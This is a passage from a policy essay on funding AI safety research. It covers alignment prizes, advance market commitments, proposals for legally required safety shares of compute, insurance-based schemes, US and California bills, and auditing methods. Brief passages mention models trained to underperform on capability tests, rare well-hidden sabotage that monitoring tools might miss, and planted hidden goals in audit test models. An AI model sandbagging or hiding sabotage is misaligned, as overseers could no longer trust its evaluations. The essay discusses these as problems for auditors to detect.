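Some funders have considered prizes thousands of times larger. According to Rethink Priorities, Karnofsky expressed tentative interest in 2022 in spending about $1 billion on an alignment prize. Delaney raises the possibility of a prize worth billions for "solving alignment", which would pay out only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with high certainty that someone had done it. He doubts that one big prize at the end is the best approach, because progress will probably come in many small steps.

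Rethink Priorities tried to estimate how much research such a prize would buy. It started with another group's estimate that people had spent a million hours on P versus NP, a computer science problem that is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Multiplying by seven gave seven million hours over about 20 years. Rethink Priorities guessed that a reasonably successful alignment prize might attract one fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours. At $1 billion, that comes to about $5,700 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid experienced safety researchers.

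The cost of each extra hour could be much higher. Researchers had worked on P versus NP for almost three decades before the Millennium Prizes began in 2000, and many would have continued without them. If the prize prompted only a tenth of the hours worked, and an alignment prize did the same, each extra hour would cost $57,000. Rethink Priorities itself came to doubt the comparison. It replies that a billion dollars is a fair price for solving a problem worth that much, and that the funder keeps the money if nobody solves it.

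It also suggests that $100 million would probably attract nearly as many entries. A commenter on the forum version of *AI safety prizes* thinks organisers overrate large sums and should work harder at seeking out entrants and giving them fast feedback. He found some essay prizes with very large awards less successful than a book review contest that was good at finding talented writers.

Frontier developers would have the best chance of winning the $1 billion grand prize because they have the most advanced models to experiment on. But the prize is less than 0.3 percent of Anthropic's valuation in February 2026. A developer that could solve alignment would earn far more by selling a system that people could trust, so the prize would hardly change its plans. Delaney suggests limiting some smaller prizes to people outside these companies, who are more likely to be motivated by the money. Applying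 the same rule to the grand prize would make it more likely to prompt research that wouldn't happen otherwise, but outsiders would struggle to show that their method worked on frontier models.

The panel would be hard to fill. Its members would need to understand the research but have no stake in the result, and many of the people who understand it best work for the developers or depend on the same few funders. The panel would also need to be very accurate. If it received 200 flawed entries and had an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly accepting each one, it would have an 87 percent chance of accepting at least one. Adding judges reduces this risk only if their mistakes differ, and researchers trained in the same small field may well make the same ones.

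A mistaken award could do much more harm than wasting the prize money. A company might build a more dangerous system because a respected panel had declared the problem solved. In the example from *Notes on risk compensation*, a company with 20 units of safety work chose a capability of 10. If a mistaken award led it to believe it had 40 units, it would choose a capability of 30, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall from 61 to 22 percent.

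A reader of Delaney's post proposes another way to spend $1 billion, with less at stake in any one decision. Starting with 2027, ten juries would judge each year's work, one in each of the following ten years. Each jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in the year being judged, so ten years of work would receive 100 awards. A later jury could ignore a result that had impressed an earlier one but had since turned out to be wrong. However, researchers would have to guess what future juries would value, and many would wait years to be paid. Nobody would announce a target in advance, so these would also be awards for past work. They would produce new research only if researchers trusted the juries and could afford to wait.

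Rethink Priorities recommends that funders launch a conventional prize only after nearly all alignment researchers accept the question, a survey of likely entrants is generally positive, and a strong sceptic has tried to find fault with the question. It also reports a suggestion to run several $10 million contests instead of one $100 million contest, since mathematicians, philosophers and engineers would respond to different problems. Mistakenly awarding one of the smaller prizes would also be less harmful, because the winner would have claimed to solve only a small part of alignment.

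## Advance market commitments

*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) describes the basic form of an advance market commitment, in which donors create a fund that pays a fixed subsidy on each unit sold until the money runs out. The supplier earns money only when someone buys a unit, so a product that would satisfy a prize's judges but disappoints its users earns little. A prize for a working prototype, by contrast, pays the winner in full even if nobody ever uses the invention.

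The idea came from work on diseases such as malaria, which mostly affect people too poor to attract drug companies. Kremer, Levin and Snyder's *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) reviews the theory and the first large trial, a vaccine scheme that all three helped design.

### How the parts fit together

A company might consider developing a device that lets a server run AI models but not train them. Development would cost $60 million, with an even chance of failure, and each unit would then cost $4,000 to make. Data centres would buy 50,000 units at $5,000 each. The company would make $50 million on those sales, less than the development cost, so it would not start the project.

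A funder now publishes a specification, which might require the device to block training and slow ordinary use by no more than 2 percent. The funder sets aside $100 million and promises to add $5,000 to the price of each of the first 20,000 qualifying units. In return, the company must never charge data centres more than $5,000 per unit. The company would make $120 million on the first 20,000 units and $30 million on the rest. An even chance of making $150 million is worth $75 million, so risking $60 million becomes worthwhile.

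The funder pays nothing if the company fails, and $10 million if the device meets the specification but is so awkward that data centres buy only 2,000. With a $100 million prize for the same prototype, the funder would have paid the full amount.

The price ceiling stops the company from exploiting a monopoly once the top-ups end, and a legal guarantee protects the company. Without the guarantee, buyers could offer $4,100 a unit after the company has spent its $60 million, and it would accept because a small margin is better than none. A company that expects this will not invest. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and the funder's promise solves it only if the funder cannot back out.

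A fixed top-up still gives a company with no rival little reason to build a large factory. The company could build a small one, sell 2,000 devices a year and collect the whole $100 million over ten years. A larger factory would only bring the money sooner. Kremer and colleagues therefore recommend tying a supplier's share of the fund to the yearly output it promises.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

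In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. That year Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards a vaccine. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in low-income countries, launched the scheme in 2009. The World Bank managed the donors' money, and an independent committee decided which vaccines met the specification.

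Suppliers signed ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. The fund added another $3.50 a dose for about the first fifth. Planners expected a need for 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year received 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* lists the contracts that followed.

| Signed | Supplier | Doses promised per year | Price cap at signing | Share of fund |
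|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK and Pfizer | 60 million | $3.50 | $450 million |
| December 2011 | GSK and Pfizer | 36 million | $3.50 | $270 million |
| July 2013 | GSK and Pfizer | 50 million | $3.40 | $375 million |
| April 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $2.95 | $142.5 million |
| June 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $2.00 | $75 million |

Purchases rose from 7 million doses in 2010 to 164 million in 2016 and stood at 161 million in 2019, according to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report*. Precision Vaccinations (2021) reports another 139 million for 2020, which brings the total to about 1.16 billion. The top-ups were a small part of later spending. Gavi paid $448 million for the vaccine in 2019, of which $74 million came from the fund and the rest from Gavi's general budget.

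Two days after the Serum Institute signed its contract, the donors moved the remaining money to a new fund for COVID-19 vaccines (Usher 2020, *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender*). Going by the amounts in the table, about $190 million was left.

### New research or faster supply

The scheme probably did very little to speed up the development of suitable vaccines, which was one of its stated aims. Boston Consulting Group's evaluation, *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), found that the GSK and Pfizer vaccines were already in advanced development when the designers chose the disease in 2006. Both arrived in 2010, about when the companies had expected before the scheme existed. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières adds in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that an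 earlier pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000. It argues that poor countries lacked the vaccine because of its price, and that the designers therefore picked a disease that could not test whether the method stimulates research.

The Serum Institute's vaccine is the most likely example of research prompted by the commitment, because it was at an early stage in 2006. But the institute also had grants from the Gates Foundation, and its vaccine qualified only in December 2019, a year before the scheme ended. Gavi's final evaluation, based partly on interviews with 71 experts, found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated any new vaccine in the pipeline. It credited the scheme with encouraging multi-dose vials, which lowered costs, and with showing manufacturers that poorer countries were a market worth serving.

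The evidence that the commitment sped up supply is much better. Boston Consulting Group concluded that GSK and Pfizer had built extra capacity in response to the contracts, although some expansion was already under way. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage. The researchers calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if its coverage had grown at the slower rotavirus pace.

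Not all of those 67 million children can be credited to the commitment. Before it began, other programmes had raised awareness of the disease, and the WHO had strongly recommended the vaccine. According to Gavi's evaluation, demand would plausibly have been high anyway. *Unjournal evals*, a review of Kremer and colleagues' paper, describes the paper's figures as rough calculations. The three economists acknowledge that nobody knows when the vaccines would have appeared, or at what price, without the scheme. They argue that even a small chance of speeding up adoption made the scheme worthwhile, because the vaccine prevents so much illness for its cost.

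UNICEF, which bought the vaccine on Gavi's behalf, left part of the expected demand out of the early contracts so that a third supplier could compete for it. GSK and Pfizer therefore expanded more slowly than they might have. MSF puts the shortages between 2012 and 2014 at up to 29 million doses and estimates that 26 million children were born without access to the vaccine as a result.

MSF also thinks that the fund overpaid. GSK and Pfizer received 82 percent of the money, and the Serum Institute later accepted $2.00 a dose. Kremer and colleagues agree that at least one of the original suppliers would probably have taken less than $3.50. But the designers did not know the lowest price the suppliers would accept, and a refusal would have led to deaths. In one of Kremer and colleagues' calculations, $3.50 is the better offer if there is even a 4 percent risk that the companies would refuse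 $2.00. The same reasoning would justify a generous price for a safety device that prevented a catastrophe, but it also gives suppliers a strong reason to hide their costs.

### Buying carbon removal

Frontier, a group of corporate buyers, uses the same idea for a technology at an earlier stage, paying companies to take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it permanently. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched it in 2022 with $925 million. Frontier announced a second round in *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), bringing the total to $1.8 billion. Anthropic was among the new buyers, so at least one frontier AI developer has joined a scheme of this kind.

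By October 2026 the buyers had signed contracts worth $679 million for about 1.84 million tons, an average of roughly $370 a ton, according to Frontier's *Progress*. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5 percent of the contracted amount, with more than two thirds of that delivered since November 2025. Frontier expects some deliveries to come late or not at all.

Unlike the vaccine fund, Frontier did not fix a price or quantity in advance. It selects suppliers with the help of more than 60 technical reviewers and negotiates a price with each supplier, so its role is partly that of a grant-maker choosing whom to fund. It also pays some of the money up front, offering young companies research grants or early payments for small purchases, usually between $250,000 and $1.5 million. More mature suppliers get contracts of $10 million to $50 million that pay on delivery. Frontier's *Annual update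 2025* reports that these larger contracts made up $254 million of the $264 million that buyers committed that year.

Companies in Frontier's portfolio began building plants in 2025 that could remove another 1.4 million tons a year. Some of them might have found other customers or investors, so that figure does not measure how much of this capacity exists because of Frontier. Still, Frontier's buyers are paying for methods that were far less proven than the GSK and Pfizer vaccines, and they have had to pay the least proven suppliers before delivery.

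### What a safety fund could buy

As of October 2026, no funder has completed an advance market commitment for AI safety, and none appears to have started one. The clearest proposal is Delaney's, which is for devices like the one in the example. These would restrict data centres to inference (running trained models), so governments could use them to enforce a pause in training while companies kept serving customers.

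Such devices are part of the wider field of verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could verify many international AI agreements without speculative technological advances. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, while others would need major investment in developing and installing equipment. If that is right, part of the problem resembles the one with the pneumococcal vaccine, where an advance market commitment was effective at getting factories built.

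Advance market commitments could also support tools for auditors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes hardware that could report how much compute a developer used, or what kind of training it did, without exposing trade secrets. Outside auditors could also test a model without direct access to its weights. A fund could top up the price of each unit installed or each audit completed.

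These products differ in who would want to buy them. IFP's *Faster AI diffusion through hardware-based verification* argues that customers want proof that they get the model they paid for, and that data centres want to prove that they keep their clients' work confidential. It compares today's AI market to the used-car market before the odometer. A top-up could help verification hardware reach the market sooner, but if demand is as strong as IFP believes, companies may build it without one.

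A data centre gains nothing from an inference-only device, which would stop it from training models, so it would buy one only if a law or treaty required it to. It would then have reason to choose the cheapest device that passed inspection, or even one that was easy to defeat. Countries that buy a vaccine want it to work, so their willingness to pay is a useful test of quality. With an inference-only device, it is the other parties to the agreement who want it to work, and they would have to choose and test it themselves. The funder would learn very little from sales to data centres.

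The field may also be too small to respond to a promise of future sales. Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, estimated in August 2026 that the world had spent less than £15 million on technical research into verifying international AI agreements and had only about 15 engineers working on it full time. He runs a company that develops this technology, and he would welcome public money. He asks the UK government for grants, a verification team at AISI and joint experiments with industry, but not for a purchase commitment. With so few engineers, it seems right for this direct support to come first. A fund could promise to buy devices later, once prototypes had shown what a specification should require.

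### The UK's promise to buy AI chips

The UK government has committed to buying AI hardware, but its purpose is industrial. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets aside £150 million as an advance commitment to buy novel chips from start-ups and British chip designers. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes it as an advance market commitment for inference chips, with the award due in summer 2026. The government's summary mentions no safety requirement. Under an earlier £100 million plan, the government was to buy chips that met set performance standards, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*.

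Chips that run models more cheaply are a capability gain. Some inference chips may be poorly suited to training, but that is a by-product of their design and would not stop a determined developer as a purpose-built lock might. The government could also have used the same £150 million to reward security features, for example by paying more for chips that can securely report how they are being used. Suppliers would then have had reason to develop those features before any treaty required them.

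Two other UK schemes are more relevant to AI safety but are not purchase commitments. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* offers research and development contracts of £250,000 to £10 million, and one strand covers ways to assess and reduce the risks of AI agents. UK Government's *Secure AI infrastructure* asks companies, including verification specialists, what they could supply. Officials could use the answers to write a specification.

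### Alignment research has no unit

Advance market commitments are a poor fit for basic alignment research. A vaccine fund can count doses and Frontier can count tons of carbon removed, but there is no sensible unit for measuring how well researchers understand a model's reasoning. Paying for each paper would encourage researchers to publish more, but not necessarily to understand more. Paying for each use doesn't work either, because the openness that makes research valuable to society also lets any developer copy a published method without buying anything, so the fund has no sales to top up.

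Nobody can yet write the specification that an advance market commitment would need, for the same reasons that make a technical prize for alignment difficult. A panel of experts can judge a prize without one, but an advance market commitment also depends on customers, who are bad at judging the failures that matter most. A developer can tell whether a monitoring tool slows down its product, but not whether the tool would catch a rare, well-hidden attempt at sabotage.

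An advance market commitment can support safety research by paying for a service that depends on it. Suppose developers paid $200,000 to audit each new model, and a fund committed to add $800,000 if the auditor could find hidden goals in a fresh set of test models at a stated rate. An auditing company would then have a reason to pay for interpretability research, and it could keep its tools private enough to earn money from them. The funder wouldn't have to know which method would work. The original proposal for a malaria vaccine commitment had the same advantage, since donors could specify what the vaccine must do without knowing how to make one.

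This reply works for the parts of alignment that researchers can build a test for. It shares the weakness of the hidden-trigger contest, since the auditor would be searching for goals that somebody had planted. Like other pull funding, it would also favour companies that could afford to wait for their money. Kremer and colleagues intended purchase commitments to supplement grants, and even the Serum Institute, a vaccine manufacturer that could hope to be paid from a $1.5 billion fund, relied on both.

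## Proposals to require a safety share of spending or compute

A required safety share would make developers devote a legal minimum of their own spending or compute to safety research, whereas grants, prizes and purchase commitments need funding from a government or a philanthropist. No country appears to have made such a requirement law, so for now the proposals have to be judged on their design.

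### Budgets, compute and common funds

The simplest requirement is a share of the research budget. Under a 10 percent rule, a developer that spends $6 billion a year on research would have to spend at least $600 million of it on safety. It could divide the money between staff and chips as it liked. The developer would also be the first to decide which work counts as safety research, which would give it an incentive to relabel other work as safety.

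A compute requirement is harder to meet through creative accounting than a spending requirement, since a company can't meet it by raising salaries. But a company with too few safety researchers might fill its quota with experiments of little value. The rule would also have to specify how to measure compute. Counting calculations rather than hours of chip time would prevent a company from giving its safety teams the oldest chips and keeping the fastest for capability research.

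Under a levy, the developer must pay its $600 million into a common fund, and somebody else picks the projects. The fund can support exploratory work that no company would pay for, though its researchers may not get access to the newest models. The levy could also lead the developer to cut safety research that it would otherwise have funded.

Requiring a safety share of the budget also makes capability research more expensive. If a fraction s of the budget must go to safety, every extra dollar of other research requires another s / (1 − s) dollars of safety research. That is 11 cents at 10 percent, 33 cents at 25 percent and 50 cents at one third. The rule has this effect only if the company would otherwise spend less than the minimum. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) discusses who would bear the cost of a compute share.

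### The call for a third

The best-known figure comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), who in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* called on major technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to a list of research problems and to "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". The 25 signatories included three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. VentureBeat reported the call a week before the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety, and *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

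The list begins with problems that researchers must solve to make AI reliably safe: overseeing AI systems and keeping them honest, making them behave well in unfamiliar situations, understanding their inner workings, reducing bias, and preparing for failures seen so far only in theory or in the laboratory. It also includes work that would help governments or limit the damage, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and alignment, risk assessment, and defences against cyberattacks, biological threats and influence campaigns that use AI. A company could therefore meet much of the target with work on bias or cyber defence, which it might sell to customers anyway.

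Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for a large increase. Few AI publications are about safety. Developers can often improve capabilities just by training bigger models, but they can't solve safety problems that way, and some of these problems may need breakthroughs. Preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early. These are good reasons to spend much more than companies were spending in 2023, but they don't show why the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. Bengio and colleagues don't calculate the figure from an estimate of what the research would achieve.

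The paper comes closest to justifying a one-third share by describing it as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". This comparison ignores what the research is worth. It is also imprecise, because if a budget contains only safety and capability research, a third for safety leaves twice as much for capabilities. The two are equal only if the remaining third goes to something else, such as ordinary product development.

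Bengio and colleagues asked companies to spend at least a third on safety but did not propose requiring it by law. The regulations they proposed include outside audits, incident reports and legal liability, but no penalty for a company that spends less.

### A split for compute

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a legal minimum for the share of compute used for safety. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had just signed an open letter asking the US government to help build the means to deliberately slow automated AI development. The proposal is mainly a response to that request, so its first aim is to delay dangerous capabilities and its second is to support safety research.

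In the proposal's main example, a developer must use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research or gifts of compute to safety non-profits. It may use the remaining 5 percent as it likes, including for capability research. Compared with the split that Gan assumed for a racing developer, this would provide five times as much compute for safety and a tenth as much for capabilities.

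The 70 percent minimum for customers causes most of the slowing. With only a safety minimum, a company could meet it by taking compute from its customers, as the developers in Gan's model do. The customer minimum prevents this while letting companies keep earning money. But a developer could get around it by selling model access to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

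The safety minimum would arrive in stages:

1. It starts at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect spend all of it on capabilities.
2. Companies publish the results of everything they run on this compute. They also publish the code, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
3. Researchers who want to withhold more can appeal to outside auditors. The auditors see the full records of the work and must make sure that any capability progress is published.
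4. The government adjusts these rules until the compute produces safety progress without too much capability progress, and then raises the minimum to a level such as 25 percent.

The full split would apply once AI can do all of a developer's software engineering, so that the company would rather lay off its human engineers than give up the AI. Team members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Until then, the group recommends a pilot with a safety minimum of roughly 5 to 20 percent.

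Today's researchers might not be able to use a fivefold rise in safety compute well. Gifts to non-profits would help groups that are short of chips, and AI agents like those that Chen and colleagues tested could run some of the experiments. Starting at 5 percent would also give companies time to hire.

The AI Futures Project would prefer a legal limit on the risk each company creates, as estimated by independent assessors, if a government could run such a system well. Most of the extra time gained from a fixed split comes while models are still fairly weak, but extra time is most valuable when they are strong. However, a percentage is easier to check than a risk estimate and harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes.

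### Publication as a way to enforce the rule

Any rule requiring a safety share needs a way to stop companies from counting capability research toward it. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could do this by inspection, because companies know far more about their work than officials do, and most projects probably mix safety and capability research. Drawing on an idea it credits to Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, it proposes requiring companies to publish the research they count. For most of this research, an auditor would only have to check that the company had published it.

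The argument relies on spillovers, which discourage companies from doing safety research. Spillovers can also discourage published capability research for the same reason. Suppose a faster training method would earn a developer $100 million if it stayed secret, but only $20 million if rivals could copy it. The developer would do that research on the 5 percent of its compute that is unrestricted and keep the result secret.

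Requiring publication may not be enough to keep capability work out of the safety share. The AI Futures Project argues that a company doing capability research there would pay for all the compute but share the benefit with its competitors. But the law would already oblige the company to spend that compute on published work, so the cost is the same whatever it runs. Suppose it has no unrestricted compute left, and must choose between a safety project that would earn it $5 million and a training method that would earn it $20 million if kept secret. It will choose the training method unless publishing it would reduce those earnings to less than $5 million. A developer with a long lead might well lose that much by helping its rivals catch up, but one that is already behind has less to lose.

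The group still expects some capability progress. In its forecasts, it assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which doubles the effective capability share from 5 to 10 percent. Partly because foreign developers could also read the results, the group would not force American companies to publish all their AI research unless other countries agreed to do the same.

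The main objection the proposal considers is that companies would keep their most relevant methods out of the safety experiments. A developer that had to publish its code might study an older model with a simplified training process, and miss a fault that appears only in its newest system. The exceptions and appeals are meant to prevent this. However, an auditor who must ensure that capability progress is published has to recognise it first, and the publication requirement was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary. The auditor would at least have to make it only in disputed cases.

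The AI Futures Project considers another version about as good as its own. Companies could keep the research private. Auditors would check that it was about safety and estimate how much the company's main models would gain from any capability insights, and the government would adjust the minimum to allow for those gains. This would suit research that depends on one company's secret methods, but other developers would learn nothing from the results.

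### Waiting for a warning sign

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes that the government first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. The government would offer a company incentives to move compute and staff away from such research only after the company crossed a threshold. The company could use those resources to serve customers and build applications, or for research that makes AI safer or society better able to withstand it.

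Fist and colleagues suggest possible thresholds only as illustrations, such as an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, or a series of incidents in which misaligned models cause more than a stated amount of harm. They would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) write guidelines on the thresholds, the right balance between capability research and safety techniques, and ways to keep companies commercially viable during the change.

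The proposal has no equivalent of the 25 percent, and it leaves open whether a company could decline the incentives. Fist and colleagues think it is mainly useful for planning, and they do not think current automation justifies carrying it out. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they add that they are not certain the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the drawbacks.

Requiring a safety share only after a company crosses a danger threshold avoids the cost if the danger never appears, which should make the requirement easier for sceptics to accept. But it produces no additional safety research until then, and research takes time. If a company crossed the threshold in March and expected to finish a more powerful system in June, a project begun in April might come too late. A small compulsory share from the start would at least mean that staff and experiments were already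 in place.

As a partial answer, IFP recommends an annual budget of at least $84 million for CAISI, which could then contract with frontier developers, for instance to subsidise compute for their alignment teams. These contracts could begin before any threshold applies, but they would fund the companies most able to pay for the work themselves, so the risk of crowding out their own spending is high.

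### Sharing the cost through insurance

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that any developer training a model above a certain size be required to pay the government a fee for each training run, and that the government cover disasters too large for private insurers. Developers judged less likely to cause a disaster would pay less, whereas a fixed safety share would require the same percentage from careful and careless companies.

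To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers themselves. It would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than other respondents predicted. If most respondents answer honestly, honesty is also the best strategy for the rest. Because developers have a reason to understate the danger, Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee and surveying far more independent experts than developers.

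He recommends spending the fees on safety research through quadratic funding, a matching rule that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl designed for public goods. Developers contribute to whichever projects they choose. If n developers contribute the amounts c₁ to cₙ, the government tops up the project until its total funding is

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

If three developers give $1 million each, the total is (1 + 1 + 1)², or $9 million, so the government adds $6 million. If one developer gives $3 million and the others give nothing, the government adds nothing. The rule therefore directs public money to research that several developers want, where each developer has the most reason to wait for the others to pay.

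It also corrects the amount each developer gives. With three equal contributions, an extra dollar from one developer raises the project's total by about three dollars, so each developer keeps giving until an extra dollar of research is worth only a third of a dollar to it. The last dollar of research is then worth a dollar to the three developers together, which meets the joint-profit standard.

Whether developers' contributions reach the social standard depends on the fees. If the fees reflect the danger to everyone, research that protects the public also saves developers money, so their contributions will take the public's benefit into account. If the experts underestimate a risk, the fees will be too low and developers will contribute too little to research on it.

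Quadratic funding is easy to cheat. A company that secretly divides $1 million among four subsidiaries can turn it into $4 million, because the rule treats the subsidiaries as four separate contributors. Two developers could also agree to fund each other. If each gives $1 million to its own project and $1 million to the other's, each spends $2 million and its own project receives $4 million. The public pays the remaining $4 million across the two projects, and gets nothing new for it if both would have gone ahead anyway. Trout accepts that the scheme needs defences against both tricks, and he calls for more tests of the matching rule and the survey method. The formula also sets no limit on government spending, so officials would have to reduce the top-ups if the total exceeded the fees.

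In his later article on insurance, Trout prefers to leave more to an insurer. The law would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. No company could meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned. Insurers in other industries have paid for safety research to reduce their claims, and a mutual would have an unusually strong reason to do so. Suppose research costing $50 million would cut expected claims by $25 million at each of three developers. None would pay for it alone, but their mutual would save $75 million in expected claims.

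Funding safety research through a mutual insurer would pool the cost without any official setting a percentage. However, the insurer would have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the limit of its policies. If it covered $20 billion of damage, it would treat a $1 trillion disaster as a $20 billion one, and would probably spend far too little on preventing it.

### Bills in California and Congress

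The closest thing to a legal requirement so far is California's Frontier AI Safety Act, a bill by Democratic state senator Josh Becker. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) reported in October that it would require major AI developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification. KALW gives no percentage and is inconsistent about whether the bill has been introduced yet. A percentage of "research" could refer to money, compute, staff or the number of projects. The choice of measure may matter as much as the percentage, since a company could meet a requirement based on the number of projects by running many small safety projects.

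Independent auditors might do the verifying. In September, California enacted the first state law on how they evaluate AI products, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

The main proposals in Congress address how developers manage risk but set no minimum for safety spending. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the bill would have independent, government-licensed organisations judge whether the largest developers have adequate plans for reducing catastrophic risk. Another House bill would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI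 giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes senators' discussions of a duty to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which mainly requires testing, published safety plans, incident reports and regular outside reviews, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Rules that let each company find the cheapest way to reduce danger are sensible for known problems, but they do less to encourage research that may take years or mainly help other developers. The AI Futures Project sees the same weakness in its preferred limit on risk, which would reward companies for keeping near-term danger low but might lead them to neglect long-run alignment research. A required safety share could supplement these rules by supporting such research.

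None of this is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. The wider package also includes a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models, which might override a Californian safety share. After the Democrats made large gains in the November elections, Wiblin wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to avoid a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

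### What auditors can and cannot see

Auditors checking a safety share need to know the total as well as the part that goes to safety. A developer that declares 100,000 chips and uses 25,000 for safety appears to meet a 25 percent minimum. If it also rents 20,000 undeclared chips, the true share is about 21 percent. American law requires almost no public disclosure of how companies divide their compute. Fist and colleagues urge companies to publish the breakdown but do not recommend making publication mandatory.

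The AI Futures Project would rely mainly on auditors who work inside each company with the access of a privileged employee, and on regulators who interview and protect whistleblowers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has already had employee-level access at Anthropic. An auditor with that access could read the records of each computing job, ask staff what it was for, and compare the company's sales with the compute it says it used to serve customers.

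Fist and colleagues describe several technical methods that could support or partly replace such checks, but all have limits when applied to a safety share.

| Method | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters in data centres | Whether chips are probably training models or running them | Why they are doing so, and for whom |
| Rerunning a small sample of jobs | Whether the declared jobs really ran | Jobs on undeclared chips |
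| Security features in chips | Selected facts about the code a chip is running | Whether the research is useful for safety |
| AI inspectors that read confidential records and then lose their memory of them | Answers to narrow questions, without exposing secrets | Records disguised well enough to fool the inspector |

Power meters can tell training from inference because training a large model tends to use more power, with big peaks when thousands of chips work in step, while inference uses less and varies less. A company might disguise one as the other, though probably at some expense. Even without disguise, the readings would not show whether a developer had met the 70 percent customer minimum, because AI agents doing the company's own capability research use inference, just as agents working for customers do. A meter also could not distinguish a training run meant to study deception from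 one meant to improve coding.

Fist and colleagues call these methods immature and report that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people work on them. The methods matter most for agreements between countries that do not trust each other. Within one country, Fist and colleagues think the threat of legal action may be enough without new technology, and the AI Futures Project similarly thinks government-backed auditors should suffice.

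The Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, may restrict what auditors can see. Charlie Bullock, quoted in the thezvi blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, liked the draft bill's provisions on auditors' access to information but thought they had Fourth Amendment problems. A required safety share could face the same challenge in court if enforcing it depended on reading a company's internal records.

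Penalties would also have to match the value of the compute. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). A developer that spent $10 billion a year on compute and fell five percentage points short of a required safety share would keep $500 million of compute for other uses. With the same maximum fine, and if the shortfall counted as a single violation, a year of fines would cost at most $365 million, so the company could profit from breaking the rule even if auditors caught it on the first day.

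As a further check, the AI Futures Project recommends that outsiders measure the capabilities of companies' internal models. If models improved much faster than a small capability share should allow, the government could tighten the minimums. A company might train a model to do badly on the tests, but auditors could look for this by training the model further on the same tasks to see whether hidden ability appeared.

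Auditors would find it hardest to judge whether the safety research was useful. A company could keep accurate records and meet a 25 percent minimum by running thousands of large experiments that taught nobody anything. Requiring companies to publish their safety research would at least let other researchers notice such work.

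## Who pays for a required share of compute

A law that required 25 percent of compute for safety research would leave open what the developer should do less of. The developer could serve fewer customers, which would keep its next model on schedule, or do less capability research, which would delay it. Gan compares these two options in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion to his model of racing developers. The paper is a single-author preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the code, and checked the output himself. The paper's percentages describe an assumed scenario and are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that the extra safety research is new, and estimates how much danger it would remove and what customers would give up for it.

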